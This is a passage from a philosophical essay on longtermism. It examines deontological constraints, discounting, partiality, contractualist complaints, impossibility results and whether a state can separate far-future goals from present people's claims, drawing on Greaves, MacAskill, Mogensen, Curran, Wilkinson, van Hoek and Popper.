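Greaves and MacAskill judge that $1 billion of careful spending would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. At that rate, $1 million would lower it by one in 100 million, which is enough to pass the threshold on the cautious estimate. An AI safety researcher who expects to inherit $1 million from her uncle would then be permitted to kill him for it. Even if the threshold were raised to a billion lives, ten cents of spending would be enough to pass it on the main estimate.

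Almost everyone will think that this reasoning has gone wrong, and threshold deontologists can say so in several ways. They might point out that killing the uncle is unnecessary, because the researcher could raise the money honestly. This is Greaves and MacAskill's reply about the guillotine, and it usually works. But it assumes that an alternative which does *nearly* as much good is good enough. Suppose that a crime would reduce extinction risk by one in 10,000, and a lawful project would achieve 99 per cent of that. The missing 1 per cent is still worth

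10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 100 million lives,

which is a hundred times the threshold. To use this reply, a threshold deontologist has to judge the shortfall as a share of what is at stake, not by the number of lives.

She might instead ignore very small probabilities. The uncle would then be safe, since his $1 million would change the probability of a catastrophe by only one in 100 million. But this rule protects people better against individuals than against governments. Greaves and MacAskill note that people take precautions against a one-in-a-million risk of death, such as the risk in driving 500 miles, without being considered fanatical. A state with billions to spend could change the probability of a catastrophe by more than one in a million.

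Ignoring small probabilities also has a theoretical drawback, which Greaves and MacAskill take from work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The argument uses a series of gambles that starts with a guaranteed benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of success and a much larger prize. Someone who refuses the last gamble, which offers an enormous prize at a minute probability, must at some step refuse to move from one gamble to the next. At that step, no increase in the prize would make up for a tiny drop in its probability.

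A deontologist could also refuse to add up small claims, as many people do in Jones's case. But the people whom the killing might save stand to lose their lives, just as the uncle does. She could treat their claims as small only by discounting each one because the benefit is so unlikely, and Mogensen's vaccine example shows how implausible that can be.

A more promising reply is that the threshold measures deaths and other terrible harms, and that failing to bring people into existence is neither. She would then count only the eight billion people alive now, and possibly those who will live anyway. Extinction would still pass the threshold, but an act would have to lower its probability by at least one in 8,000 to justify a killing. The uncle would be safe, and a government could not kill people for minor gains in long-run safety. The reply doesn't settle every case, since a regime that tortured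 billions of future people would be doing them terrible harm. But it removes most of the astronomical numbers without requiring anyone to ignore small probabilities.

### Constraints under uncertainty

A deontologist who allows no exceptions to constraints avoids these calculations, but she still has to decide what to do when she doesn't know whether an act would break one. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose that shooting him is permissible if he intends to kill them and absolutely wrong if he is innocent, but nobody can be certain whether he intends to.

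If any chance of killing an innocent person rules out an act, nobody may ever shoot. The same rule would forbid much else, since courts sometimes jail innocent people and ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians. An absolutist might therefore say that shooting is wrong only if the chance that the skier is innocent exceeds some limit, such as 5 per cent.

Jackson and Smith's objection to this involves two skiers on different slopes, each threatening a different group. If each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent, the marksman may shoot the first and may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

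1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8 per cent,

which is over the limit. It seems that he may do each of two things but may not do both.

Governments routinely take this kind of risk with present people's lives. A government might approve a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses if the chance of a leak that kills someone nearby is one in 10,000 each year. If it approves a thousand such laboratories, the chance of at least one fatal leak in a year is almost 10 per cent. Officials who would approve each laboratory separately may reject the programme as a whole. If the constraint applies to each decision separately, a government could avoid it by dividing a dangerous programme into enough parts.

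In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that a deontologist can consider the risk to each person separately. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if he is too likely to be innocent, and shooting the other skier doesn't affect that claim. This fits the idea that rights belong to individuals, and it explains why the marksman may shoot both. But it also allows a government to expose very many people to a small risk. If a programme exposed each of 330 million Americans to a one-in-100,000 risk of death, about 3,300 of them would die, even though everyone's risk could be within the limit.

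### The paralysis argument

Constraints also have unexpected consequences because an ordinary act will eventually affect so many people. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) claim that anyone who accepts the usual constraint on doing harm and takes long-run effects seriously ought to do almost nothing.

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) states the usual constraint that, if everything else is equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. This constraint explains why a surgeon may not kill one person and use his organs to save three, although a lifeguard may let one swimmer drown to save three others.

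Suppose someone drives to the shops and slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day or soon after. A small change in timing means a different sperm meets the egg, and a different child is born. That child will grow up, delay other people and have children of her own, so after a few centuries almost everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed if the driver had stayed at home.

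Some of these people will cause accidents, start fires or commit murders, and others will prevent them. The trip to the shops therefore leads to a great many deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and it prevents a great many that would have. The driver has no reason to expect either number to be larger. If she cared only about outcomes, she could treat the two as cancelling out and buy her groceries. But if harms count for more than benefits, they don't cancel. Suppose that the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The balance is

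1,000 − (2 × 1,000) = −1,000,

and no groceries could make up for that. Almost any other act has similar effects. In a passage quoted in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Mogensen and MacAskill conclude that "you should therefore try to do as little as possible".

They think this conclusion is absurd and consider several objections. The driver might say that other people's free choices come between her trip and the later deaths, so a murderer in the year 2200 is responsible for his crimes and she is not. This seems right about the murders, but many of the deaths will not be murders. For example, a child might drown in a river because her family moved to a town they would otherwise never have seen.

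The driver could also argue that she wrongs nobody because she makes nobody's prospects worse. As far as anyone can tell, her trip is as likely to save any given person as to kill him. But suppose a machine kills one stranger at random, saves another at random and pays $10 to whoever presses its button. Pressing the button doesn't change anyone's overall chance of dying, but most people would still think it wrong to do so for the money.

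She might add that most of those who die would never have existed without her trip, so she has not made them worse off. This reply does not cover people who would have existed anyway, including some already alive. She could also say that staying at home has as many effects as going out. That is true of outcomes, but the constraint distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. If staying at home counts as doing harm, the constraint can no longer explain why the surgeon must not act and the lifeguard may.

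The response that Mogensen and MacAskill find most promising is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term. A further example shows how this could end the paralysis. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, a donation of $10,000 lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in ten billion, which saves 10,000 lives on the cautious estimate. If making the donation has the same side effects as driving to the shops, the balance is now

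10,000 + 1,000 − (2 × 1,000) = 9,000,

so the donor may act. Going to the cinema has no such benefit to set against the harm. According to Southan's *Summary* of the paper, consequentialists must improve the long-run future if that is how they can bring about the best outcomes. Non-consequentialists might have hoped that constraints would spare them such a demanding duty. If Mogensen and MacAskill are right, the constraint on harm leads them back to it.

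This way out depends on large and uncertain estimates of the future population, and on how much worse it is to do harm than to allow it. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism*, which accepts the argument's first two premises, explains that killing one person to save billions is permissible because the ratio of benefit to harm is so high. The donor above saves 11,000 people and causes 1,000 deaths, a ratio of only 11 to one. Few deontologists would let a surgeon kill one patient to save 11, so a strict deontologist would still be paralysed.

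It seems more likely that the constraint never applied to effects like these. A deontologist can limit it to harms that an agent intends, or that she can foresee for particular people or for a group she puts at risk. She would then have to explain why causing distant, untraceable harms matters less than failing to prevent a foreseeable death, and critics may find the limit ad hoc. But the limit matches how people use the idea of a right. The fund manager took money from clients who trusted her, and each of them can say what she did to him. Someone who dies in 2300 after a chain of events that began with a drive to the shops has no such complaint against the driver.

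## Present people's claims as part of the aim

A government that respects everyone's rights still has to decide how to spend most of its budget. It could spend $1 billion on hospitals for people alive now or on research that may help people in the year 3000, and neither choice would necessarily wrong anyone. If present people's welfare is one of its aims, it has to decide how much weight to give that welfare. The longtermist sum weights everyone equally, so present people get less than a ten-thousandth of the total weight. Economists and philosophers have proposed several reasons for giving them more.

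### The discount rate

Economists compare present and future benefits with a discount rate. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, defines it as the lowest riskless return at which a project is worth doing, if people pay for the project by consuming less now. A well-known formula for the rate comes from a 1928 article by the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

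Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption, which includes health, leisure and a clean environment as well as the things people buy. The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra $100 does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. The last term, δ (delta), is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare itself counts for less because it comes later.

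Suppose η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, so people will be twice as rich in 35 years. An extra $100 will then do half as much good as it does today. The term ηg therefore lowers the value of future money, but it is not a reason to care less about future people. If they were going to be poorer, it would raise the value of money sent to them. Longtermists count lives and welfare, so δ is the important term for them.

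William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagreed, sometimes with hostility, about how quickly the world should cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Mogensen traces the dispute mainly to discounting. Nordhaus, an American economist known for his models of climate change, sets δ at 1.5 per cent. He takes the discount rate from markets, because people's saving and investing show how they trade the present against the future. If ordinary investments pay 5 per cent a year and a climate project pays 2 per cent, a government could leave future people richer by putting the money in ordinary investments.

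Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, sees no ethical reason to count people for less because they are born later. He sets δ at 0.1 per cent only to reflect his estimate of the yearly chance that humanity becomes extinct and nobody is left to receive the benefits. Nordhaus complained that this approach "stems from the British utilitarian tradition". But Mogensen points out that many opponents of utilitarianism share it, including John Rawls, perhaps its most prominent twentieth-century critic.

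A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today at 2 per cent, $52,000 at 3 per cent and $1,150 at 7 per cent. If η is 1 and consumption grows by 1.5 per cent a year, Nordhaus's δ gives a discount rate of 3 per cent. Stern's gives 1.6 per cent, at which the same benefit is worth about $204,000, or four times as much. (They also disagreed about η, which this comparison leaves out.)

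The difference is greater over the periods that interest longtermists. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley assume ten billion people a century, or about 100 million new lives a year. If each life counts for 1.5 per cent less with every year that passes before it begins, all future lives together count for

100 million ÷ 0.015 ≈ 6.7 billion

present ones, however long humanity lasts. That is fewer than the eight billion people alive today, so Nordhaus's δ would stop the far future from dominating unless population kept growing. (If it grew by 1.5 per cent a year, the growth would cancel the discount.) At Stern's rate the total is 100 billion, the same number that Thorstad reached by assuming a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every century. A longtermist can accept Stern's figure, because it describes a danger that she could try to reduce.

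Few philosophers think that time itself matters in this way. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, imagines that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. If your partner has a birthday tomorrow, the freeze gives you no reason to care less about buying a gift. Yet discounting at Nordhaus's rate would reduce the gift's value to about one three-millionth.

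The argument from markets has weaknesses too. A better investment elsewhere helps future people only if somebody makes it and keeps the proceeds for the people climate change will harm. Market returns also depend heavily on how people weigh their own pleasures now against later ones. A man who borrows at 7 per cent to pay for a holiday is impatient about his own life, but that doesn't mean he thinks pain will matter less in 2126. People not yet born cannot save, borrow or bid, so if the discount rate is taken from markets, present people's wishes determine how much future people's welfare counts.

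Experts disagree less about the final rate than this dispute suggests. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, report that philosophers strongly support a rate of 2 per cent after inflation, which most economists also favour. They put experts' views on what should determine the rate into an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's climate model, and found support for policies in line with the United Nations climate targets. The survey covered only 29 philosophers with expertise in discounting and followed a similar survey of economists, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

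Two people who agree on a discount rate of 2 per cent can also disagree about longtermism. If growth is 2 per cent, one might reach that discount rate by setting δ at zero and η at 1, and the other by setting δ at 1 per cent and η at 0.5. They would value a dollar in 2126 equally, but the first would count the welfare of someone living 1,000 years from now in full, while the second would divide it by about 21,000.

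### Partiality towards those who are closer

Stern rejects pure time preference, but he once wrote that there was "some traction" in the ethical argument that people may care more about those they are closer to. Mogensen develops this argument at length. The philosopher Simon Caney had objected to discounting on the grounds that someone's place in time does not make her less deserving or her needs less pressing. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but does not think that others have lower moral status or that strangers ought to put her first too. Philosophers call reasons like his agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting.

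He applies this to what he calls discounting for kinship. Most people think we may be strongly partial to our children, nieces and nephews, who make up the next generation. We may also be partial to our grandchildren, though less so, and the ties weaken further with each generation. Someone who gives each generation a little less weight than the one before is then discounting for distance within a family, using time only as a rough measure of it.

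Derek Parfit's first objection was that special relationships make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm, so we are not entitled to discount the suffering our pollution causes. Mogensen answers that such relationships seem to make a large difference. Many people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but he has a much stronger reason not to if the one is his own child. Parfit's second objection was that the discount rate would have to fall over time. Economists usually apply the same rate every year indefinitely, whereas partiality can fade only until a distant descendant matters as much as a stranger.

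Kinship also covers too few people. A Norwegian has no close family ties to most children in Bangladesh, whether they are born in 2030 or 2330, so kinship gives her no reason to favour the earlier ones. Mogensen thinks this problem largely disappears when a decision concerns the whole world, as climate policy does. Everyone alive now would then decide as a group, and the group could be partial to the next generation as a whole, much as parents are to their children.

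Riedener doubts that whole generations can count as relatives, and thinks the argument would discount the future too little even if they could. Kinship gives us reason to care more about our family than about strangers, but never to care less about our descendants than about strangers alive today, and those strangers still matter a great deal. To balance the expected future population, each person alive now would have to count for as much as 12,500 strangers. A parent might give her own child that much weight, but she would hardly give it to everyone on Earth. Mogensen wrote about climate policy and did not claim to have refuted longtermism.

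### Riedener's case from authenticity and meaning

Riedener tries to resist strong longtermism by looking for reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today. He assumes that a life goes well partly because it contains certain objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, whatever the person feels about them. He also assumes that life in a million years will be so different that we have almost no idea which goods it will contain.

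Riedener's first argument is about authenticity. In his example, Leah teaches Zen and praises a clarity of mind that she has never felt, though she finds the sitting tedious and would rather dance. Her life seems inauthentic because she organises it around a value that she doesn't appreciate. Riedener thinks that people who work for the far future are in a similar position. Our descendants might enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. Nobody alive today could appreciate a performance, and nobody can list the goods that will matter then. We can only hope that future people will have whatever turns out to be good for them. By contrast, a donor to a famine charity appreciates the value of food and family.

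He also argues that helping distant people adds less meaning to one's life. In his example, Egan donates to a sperm bank, and Djamila raises the child, Imani, who has a very good life. When Egan later meets Imani, he says that her happiness gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Most people will disagree, even if he could have predicted her happiness. Imani's friendships, her accordion playing and her concern for the environment reflect Djamila's care and character, and Egan had almost nothing to do with them. Someone whose donation improves a life a million years from now has even less to do with what makes that life good.

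These considerations may seem self-centred, since a drowning man will not care whether his rescuer finds the rescue meaningful. Riedener answers that they at least give people a prerogative, and that acting on them need not be selfish. He describes Kaya, a politician in Eritrea who could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating her salary to improve Chinese factory farms. If she stays to improve her country's schools, she may do so out of loyalty to other Eritreans and a belief in education, without thinking of herself.

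A harder objection is that longtermist work might do trillions of times more good than helping present people, so any fixed extra weight for them would be too small. Riedener agrees that the extra weight cannot be a fixed multiplier. He thinks that in some contexts present people should have lexical priority, so that no number of future people could outweigh them. He does not say exactly when, but it depends on a person's life as a whole. In effect, he limits how much of a life should be devoted to the far future. Hardly anyone now does anything for the far future, so most people could do much more without becoming alienated from their own lives. But a life in which every job, vote and friendship served the far future would be alienated, however many people it helped.

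Much of Riedener's argument depends on the assumption that we cannot know what will be good for distant people. If hedonists are right that pleasure makes a life go well, we already know what to give them, and Riedener accepts that this would weaken his case. Someone who shares his theory of welfare could also doubt that what is good for people will change so much. A person working to prevent a lethal plague can see why people in the distant future would not want to die of it, even without understanding their music. Even a one-in-10,000 chance that future lives will resemble ours might leave 100 billion such lives at stake. Riedener replies that so little change over hundreds of thousands of years is very unlikely, and that his point about meaning would still hold.

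His arguments also fit individuals better than governments, because a government has no life of its own to make authentic or meaningful. Yet his opening example is whether the United States should help Ukraine or invest in AI safety, and he thinks it should do both. To apply the argument to public policy, he would have to show either that citizens become alienated when their government spends for the far future, or that officials should decide as if the state were a person.

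### Comparing complaints one at a time

Contractualists avoid giving present people any extra weight. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and one person's objection cannot be added to another's. A hundred people who each want to avoid a headache therefore cannot outweigh one person who will otherwise die, because none of the hundred has as strong an objection.

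Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that longtermist projects do badly under this rule. She grants that future people have complaints just as present people do, and she leaves aside the effects of our choices on who exists and how many. In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove it. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. There is money for only one of the two. The pill would save

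100,000,000 × 0.00005 = 5,000 lives

in expectation, and the treatment would save one. But if each complaint depends on how much an option improves that person's own prospects, Arthur's is about 20,000 times stronger than anyone else's, so he should get the treatment.

The same comparison works with longtermist numbers. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves a billion lives in expectation on the cautious estimate. The same sum spent on bednets saves 250,000, at $4,000 a life. AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives, so anyone who adds up lives would choose it. If a net costs $5 and protects one person, 800 nets save one life, so each recipient's chance of death falls by 1 in 800. Each future person's chance of losing her life falls by 1 in 100,000. The recipient's complaint is therefore 125 times stronger, and a contractualist would buy the nets.

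In Arthur's case, a contractualist might reply that about 5,000 people will die without the pill, even though nobody can yet name them. Their complaints would be as strong as his, and contractualists allow numbers to decide between equally strong complaints, so the pills should be handed out. Curran accepts that this reply has some force when the risks are independent. But asteroid strikes and unaligned AI pose all-or-nothing risks. If the disease worked that way, either all 100 million people would die or none would, and the pills would most probably save nobody. Each person's complaint would still be based on only a 0.005 per cent chance of death.

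This reasoning also counts against ordinary public safety measures. Curran describes a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would protect the city, but the same money could save Donald, a patient elsewhere who will otherwise die. Most people think a government should protect the city, but contractualism seems to favour Donald. It would also favour him over Shulman and Thornley's programme, which lowers each American's risk of death by only about 1 in 1,800.

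Curran thinks a contractualist would find this hard to accept, and offers two ways to avoid it. One is for a government to justify its disaster projects as a group. If it built defences for 10,000 cities, each with an independent 0.05 per cent chance of a deadly eruption, it would be over 99 per cent certain to save at least one of them. She thinks longtermists couldn't justify any practical number of projects this way, because the chances are too small. But she admits that a group with only a 70 per cent chance of saving anyone would still be hard to justify against Donald's claim, and that officials could add a useless project to a justified group without weakening the case for the group.

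She also suggests that the low probabilities have different sources. Earthquake-resistant buildings work, and only the timing of the earthquake is uncertain, so the chance that they save lives grows over time. Efforts to steer the far future are unlikely to succeed because nobody knows how to do it reliably. The distinction is plausible, but it doesn't count against every longtermist project. Like the buildings, a system that could reliably deflect asteroids would have a low chance of being useful mainly because large asteroids are rare. Curran accepts that contractualists can support some long-term projects, especially those with a high chance of working. Leaving money in trust might qualify, but speeding up progress by five years would benefit each future person only slightly, so each would have only a weak complaint if we didn't do it.

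### Rights before birth

Curran assumes that a future person's complaint would be as strong as a present person's if the risks were equal. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, denies this. He sets consequentialism aside and asks what longtermism looks like if people have rights. Suppose a government can prevent climate damage to people living 2,000 years from now, but spends the money on trivial benefits for its own citizens. Floris thinks the government wrongs those future people now, even if another generation repairs the damage in time.

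Floris argues that future people have rights, so we can wrong them now although they don't exist yet. He bases these rights on their being "expected persons", meaning persons with a sufficient probability of existing. He compares them with the dead, whose wishes we can respect for their sake even though they no longer exist.

He thinks these rights are weaker than those of present people. A chance to educate poor children is valuable only because educating them is valuable, and he infers that the education is worth more than the chance. He reasons that expected persons likewise matter only because persons do, so persons have a higher status. This inequality is temporary, since someone born in the year 4000 will have full status once she exists.

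A future person's serious interest can still outweigh a present person's trivial one. But if the interests were equally weighty, Floris would have the government spend the climate money on feeding people who are hungry now. He concludes that the far future can be *a* key moral priority but not *the* key one, so he accepts longtermism and rejects strong longtermism.

The broken glass in the forest is a problem for this view. A child who steps on it in 500 years will be a full person when it cuts her, and it is hard to see why her right should have been weaker when someone buried the glass. The conclusion about strong longtermism also depends on whether weaker rights can add up. If they can, the rights of all future people would outweigh those of everyone alive now unless the difference in strength were enormous. To avoid this, Floris needs a limit on adding up claims, such as the contractualist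 one, but he does not argue for it.

### What it costs to reject longtermism

Many critics think longtermism would be false even if the future were certain to be enormous and we had good ways to improve it. Wilkinson replies with a series of impossibility results, each showing that these critics must give up at least one principle that is hard to reject. The results are about which outcomes are better, not what anyone ought to do.

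One of them uses three principles:

- *Anonymity*: if two outcomes contain the same number of people at the same levels of welfare, they are equally good, whoever those people are.
- *Same-Person Pareto*: if two outcomes contain exactly the same people at the same levels of welfare, they are equally good. If someone is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off, that one is better.
- *Transitivity*: if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

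Suppose Ana is alive now and everyone else will live later. A score of 1 means a great life, 0 means an okay life that is still worth living, and a dash means the person never exists. Who is born depends on what we do, so A and B have different future people.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: favour the present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| B: favour the future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
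| C: for comparison | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

B and C each contain two great lives and one okay life, so by Anonymity they are equally good. C contains the same people as A, and Ben is better off in C, so by Same-Person Pareto C is better than A. By Transitivity, B is better than A. Anyone who claims that improving the future can never be better than improving the present must reject one of these three principles.

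People who discount for time reject Anonymity. If the future people live 100 years from now, Nordhaus's δ gives each of them a weight of about 0.23. A then scores 1, B scores 0.45 and C scores 1.23, so B and C are no longer equally good. People who discount also reject part of Same-Person Pareto, because they think an outcome is worse if the same lives are lived later. But whether they can dismiss longtermism still depends on the facts. With five great lives in the future instead of two, B would score about 1.13, which is higher than A.

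Partiality also conflicts with Anonymity if it affects which outcome is better, because it would then matter whether Ana or Dev had the great life. But a father who saves his own daughter instead of two strangers need not claim that he has made the world better. Riedener similarly grants that longtermist actions may do more good but denies that we always ought to choose them, so he can keep all three principles. Mogensen's agent-relative reasons allow the same reply.

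Curran can keep them as well, because her contractualist compares people's complaints about an act and does not rank outcomes. But critics who turn complaints into a ranking may say that A is better than B because it is better for Ana and worse for nobody, since Dev and Eve would never exist in A to complain. Suppose we add an outcome D, which contains Ben at 1, Dev at 0 and a new person, Finn, at 0. Dev is the only person in both B and D, and he is better off in B. Ben is the only person in both D and A, and he is better off in D. So A is better than B, B is better than D, and D is better than A, which means these critics give up Transitivity. Wilkinson uses the same cycle to prove a second result, which keeps Same-Person Pareto and Transitivity but replaces Anonymity with the weaker assumption that any two outcomes with equal numbers of people can be compared.

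Wilkinson then extends the results to projects with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of improving the future. Suppose B's future people could exchange their great lives for a one-in-1,000 chance of fantastic ones, with okay lives otherwise. If the welfare gap between a fantastic life and an okay one is more than 1,000 times the gap between a great life and an okay one, the gamble gives each of them higher expected welfare and leaves Ana no worse off. The gamble therefore seems better than B, and so better than A. Wilkinson also shows that a weaker assumption about individual prospects would do, in response to the possible objection that a cautious person would refuse the gamble.

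A contractualist who judges complaints by expected welfare could accept this too, since each future person would have more to gain than Ana has to lose. Curran's case against longtermism therefore depends on how little our actions can improve any one future person's prospects. Wilkinson does not object to arguments of that kind. He thinks critics should argue about the facts, as Thorstad does when he doubts that the future will contain so many people.

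## The objection that the two cannot be separated

A decision-maker who uses weights or floors must be able to describe the far future and the claims of present people separately, and then combine them. Some critics argue that she cannot, because a state is made of its citizens and so has no separate goal to pursue. Others say that distant goals corrupt the officials who pursue them, that people's present wishes are already partly about the future, or that a government can change those wishes until they no longer limit it. Any of these objections might show that the separation makes no sense, or only that relying on it is dangerous.

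### A state made of its citizens

The most sweeping claim comes from AJ van Hoek's *A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar*, a forum essay replying to their chapter on longtermist societies. He wrote it with help from two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT-5, but says the ideas are his own and grew out of his work on how infections spread through networks.

Van Hoek starts from an ordinary Tuesday. The lights stay on and the clinic has antibiotics because many people notice problems, learn from them, decide what to do, act and make repairs. He calls this a loop, and thinks a society lasts exactly as long as the loop keeps running. On his view, the far future is only a later turn of the same loop, so nobody can sacrifice the present for it. In the comments he applies this to government, arguing that a state's capacity consists of relations among people, much as his own intelligence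 lies in the connections between his neurons. He concludes that a state cannot optimise for the long run while managing its people's preferences as constraints.

The conclusion does not follow. An orchestra consists of its players, yet it can aim for the best possible concert and still refuse to rehearse for more than three hours a day. The separation would be incoherent only if present welfare and long-run prospects always rose and fell together, and they do not. Citizens can live well for fifty years by draining an aquifer that their grandchildren will need, or pay for a seed store that none of them will ever open.

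Mutual dependence is easy to include in a constrained problem. In the earlier example of a state whose people produce its resources, long-run spending depended on how well they lived, and the state still had a best level of spending on them. The objective can even depend on whether the state meets the constraint. Take the society with a fixed 100 units and a floor of 80 on present welfare, and suppose that breaking the floor would damage the institutions that make safety spending work. With x units of spending, future value is

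V(1 − e^(−x/10)) if the society keeps the floor, and

q·V(1 − e^(−x/10)) if it breaks the floor,

where q is the share of the benefit that survives the damage. By keeping the floor, the society secures 86 per cent of V. By breaking it and spending all 100 units, it secures almost exactly q·V. A society that cared only about the far future would therefore keep the floor whenever q was below about 0.86, however large V became. Unlike the fixed cost of a conflict with voters, the damage here grows with the stakes.

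So if van Hoek is right about how societies work, longtermists have a strong reason to accept a constraint. But the constraint would protect the loop, and some people contribute little to it. Van Hoek denies that he is appealing to the intrinsic value of present lives. As an illustration, he asks what an artificial general intelligence would need to last a million years. He lists working infrastructure, a variety of approaches, and the ability to detect its own errors and adapt, but not human beings. Like the argument from productivity, this argument gives a state little reason to care for a dying patient.

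### Goals that nobody can check

Van Hoek's other argument, which applies whatever a state is made of, concerns how officials are judged. An official whose goal lies centuries away cannot show that she has reached it, so her superiors judge her by something they can count, such as inspections carried out or reports published. Once careers depend on the count, people improve the count at the expense of the goal, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Van Hoek expects worse to follow, with the state promoting believers, treating doubt as disloyalty and making it harder to leave, while the future people it claims to serve cannot complain.

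Even the first step can require a large sacrifice. Suppose the society spends the 20 units its floor allows, but half of them go to work that raises the official score without improving safety. It then secures 63 per cent of V while believing it has secured 86 per cent, and present people have still given up the full 20 units. If it discovered the shortfall but could not stop the waste, it would have to spend 40 units to reach 86 per cent, which would leave present people with only 60.

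Van Hoek's main historical example is Soviet planning. In his account, factories judged by tonnage made heavy, useless goods, farms reported hectares planted whatever the soil was like, and engineers stopped reporting faults. He cites no historians for this, and part of it fits his theory badly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the collectivisation of agriculture caused a steep fall in production and some 10 million deaths, partly from starvation and partly because Soviet leaders had peasants killed. This failure was visible within a year, when the harvest failed. But the leaders suppressed criticism of their programmes, and the Bolsheviks had banned rival parties before the first five-year plan began in 1928. The example is therefore better evidence of the effects of silencing critics than of setting goals that are hard to verify.

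The philosopher Karl Popper explained more fully how the two are connected. He contrasted "utopian" with "piecemeal" social engineering. A utopian starts with a blueprint of the ideal society and judges every step by whether it leads there. A piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, to remove a known evil, and corrects the change if it goes wrong. In a 1940 lecture, reproduced in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022), Popper asked how even a benevolent dictator would fare with a blueprint. Rebuilding a whole society causes years of hardship, so the dictator has to ignore many complaints. In suppressing the unreasonable ones he also suppresses the reasonable ones, and then he cannot find out whether his measures are doing any good.

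In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address, Popper also argued that no scientific method can settle which ideal is right, so disagreements about ideals resemble religious disputes. Achieving an ideal also takes so long that people's ideals will change before the work is finished. If the planners accept the change, their earlier steps may have led away from the new goal, and if they don't, they have to stop people from changing their minds.

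A longtermist with a detailed picture of the best civilisation in the year 10,000 would face this choice, but one who wants to prevent pandemics would not, because her successors will need to survive, whatever their ideals. MacAskill leans towards the more modest kind of aim. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that he wants a "morally exploratory world" and fears "value lock-in", an event that would make one set of values persist for an extremely long time. Popper himself listed epidemics among the evils that governments should fight, worried that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation, and thought an international police force was a realistic goal. He would probably have approved of safer laboratories and wastewater monitoring, two of the measures that Shulman and Thornley propose.

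Popper's method does have a serious gap when it comes to extinction. Piecemeal reformers learn from their mistakes, so they must survive them. Governments can test parts of a defence, such as how quickly a monitoring network detects a new strain of influenza, but they cannot learn from an extinction afterwards. Popper's categories are also hard to apply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political works, and he became an unambiguous opponent of Soviet communism only later. If he could misjudge a case like that, officials may struggle to tell which kind of project they are running.

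The argument about corruption is strongest against a strict longtermist state, which would direct everything towards goals that nobody can check. Van Hoek concedes that it does not count against partial longtermism within institutions that can correct themselves. He would want evidence of results within years or decades, decisions that later governments can reverse, and critics funded from the budgets they criticise. He cites the Montreal Protocol as a long-term policy that worked because people could verify its results early.

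However, he writes that the distinction between partial and strict longtermism is unstable, because a partial version tends to drift towards the strict one. He gives no example of a democracy where this has happened. Democracies have planned for decades to bury nuclear waste that will be dangerous for many thousands of years, and critics of those plans still speak freely. Officials also chase misleading measures when they serve present people, as when a hospital manages its waiting list to meet a target, but patients can complain about the hospital. People in the year 3000 cannot complain now about a long-term programme, so complaints from people alive now are among the few checks on it, which is a reason to let their preferences constrain it.

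### A goal that keeps receding

A century before Popper, the Russian writer Alexander Herzen attacked distant goals on behalf of the people who have to work for them. He wrote *From the Other Shore* in response to the failed European revolutions of 1848. In a passage quoted in *Alexander Herzen’s radical liberalism* (2022), a speaker asks whether people alive today must be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up part of a building, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". He also compares them to galley slaves dragging a barge through mud, with the words "progress in the future" written on its bows. He says that progress is infinite, so the work left to do never shrinks, and that "an end that is infinitely remote is not an end" but a trap. He thinks people should have a nearer end, such as a wage or pleasure in the work. *revolutionaries readily sacrifice* (2014) points out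 that the speaker is a sceptic in a dialogue, so the speech may not give Herzen's whole view.

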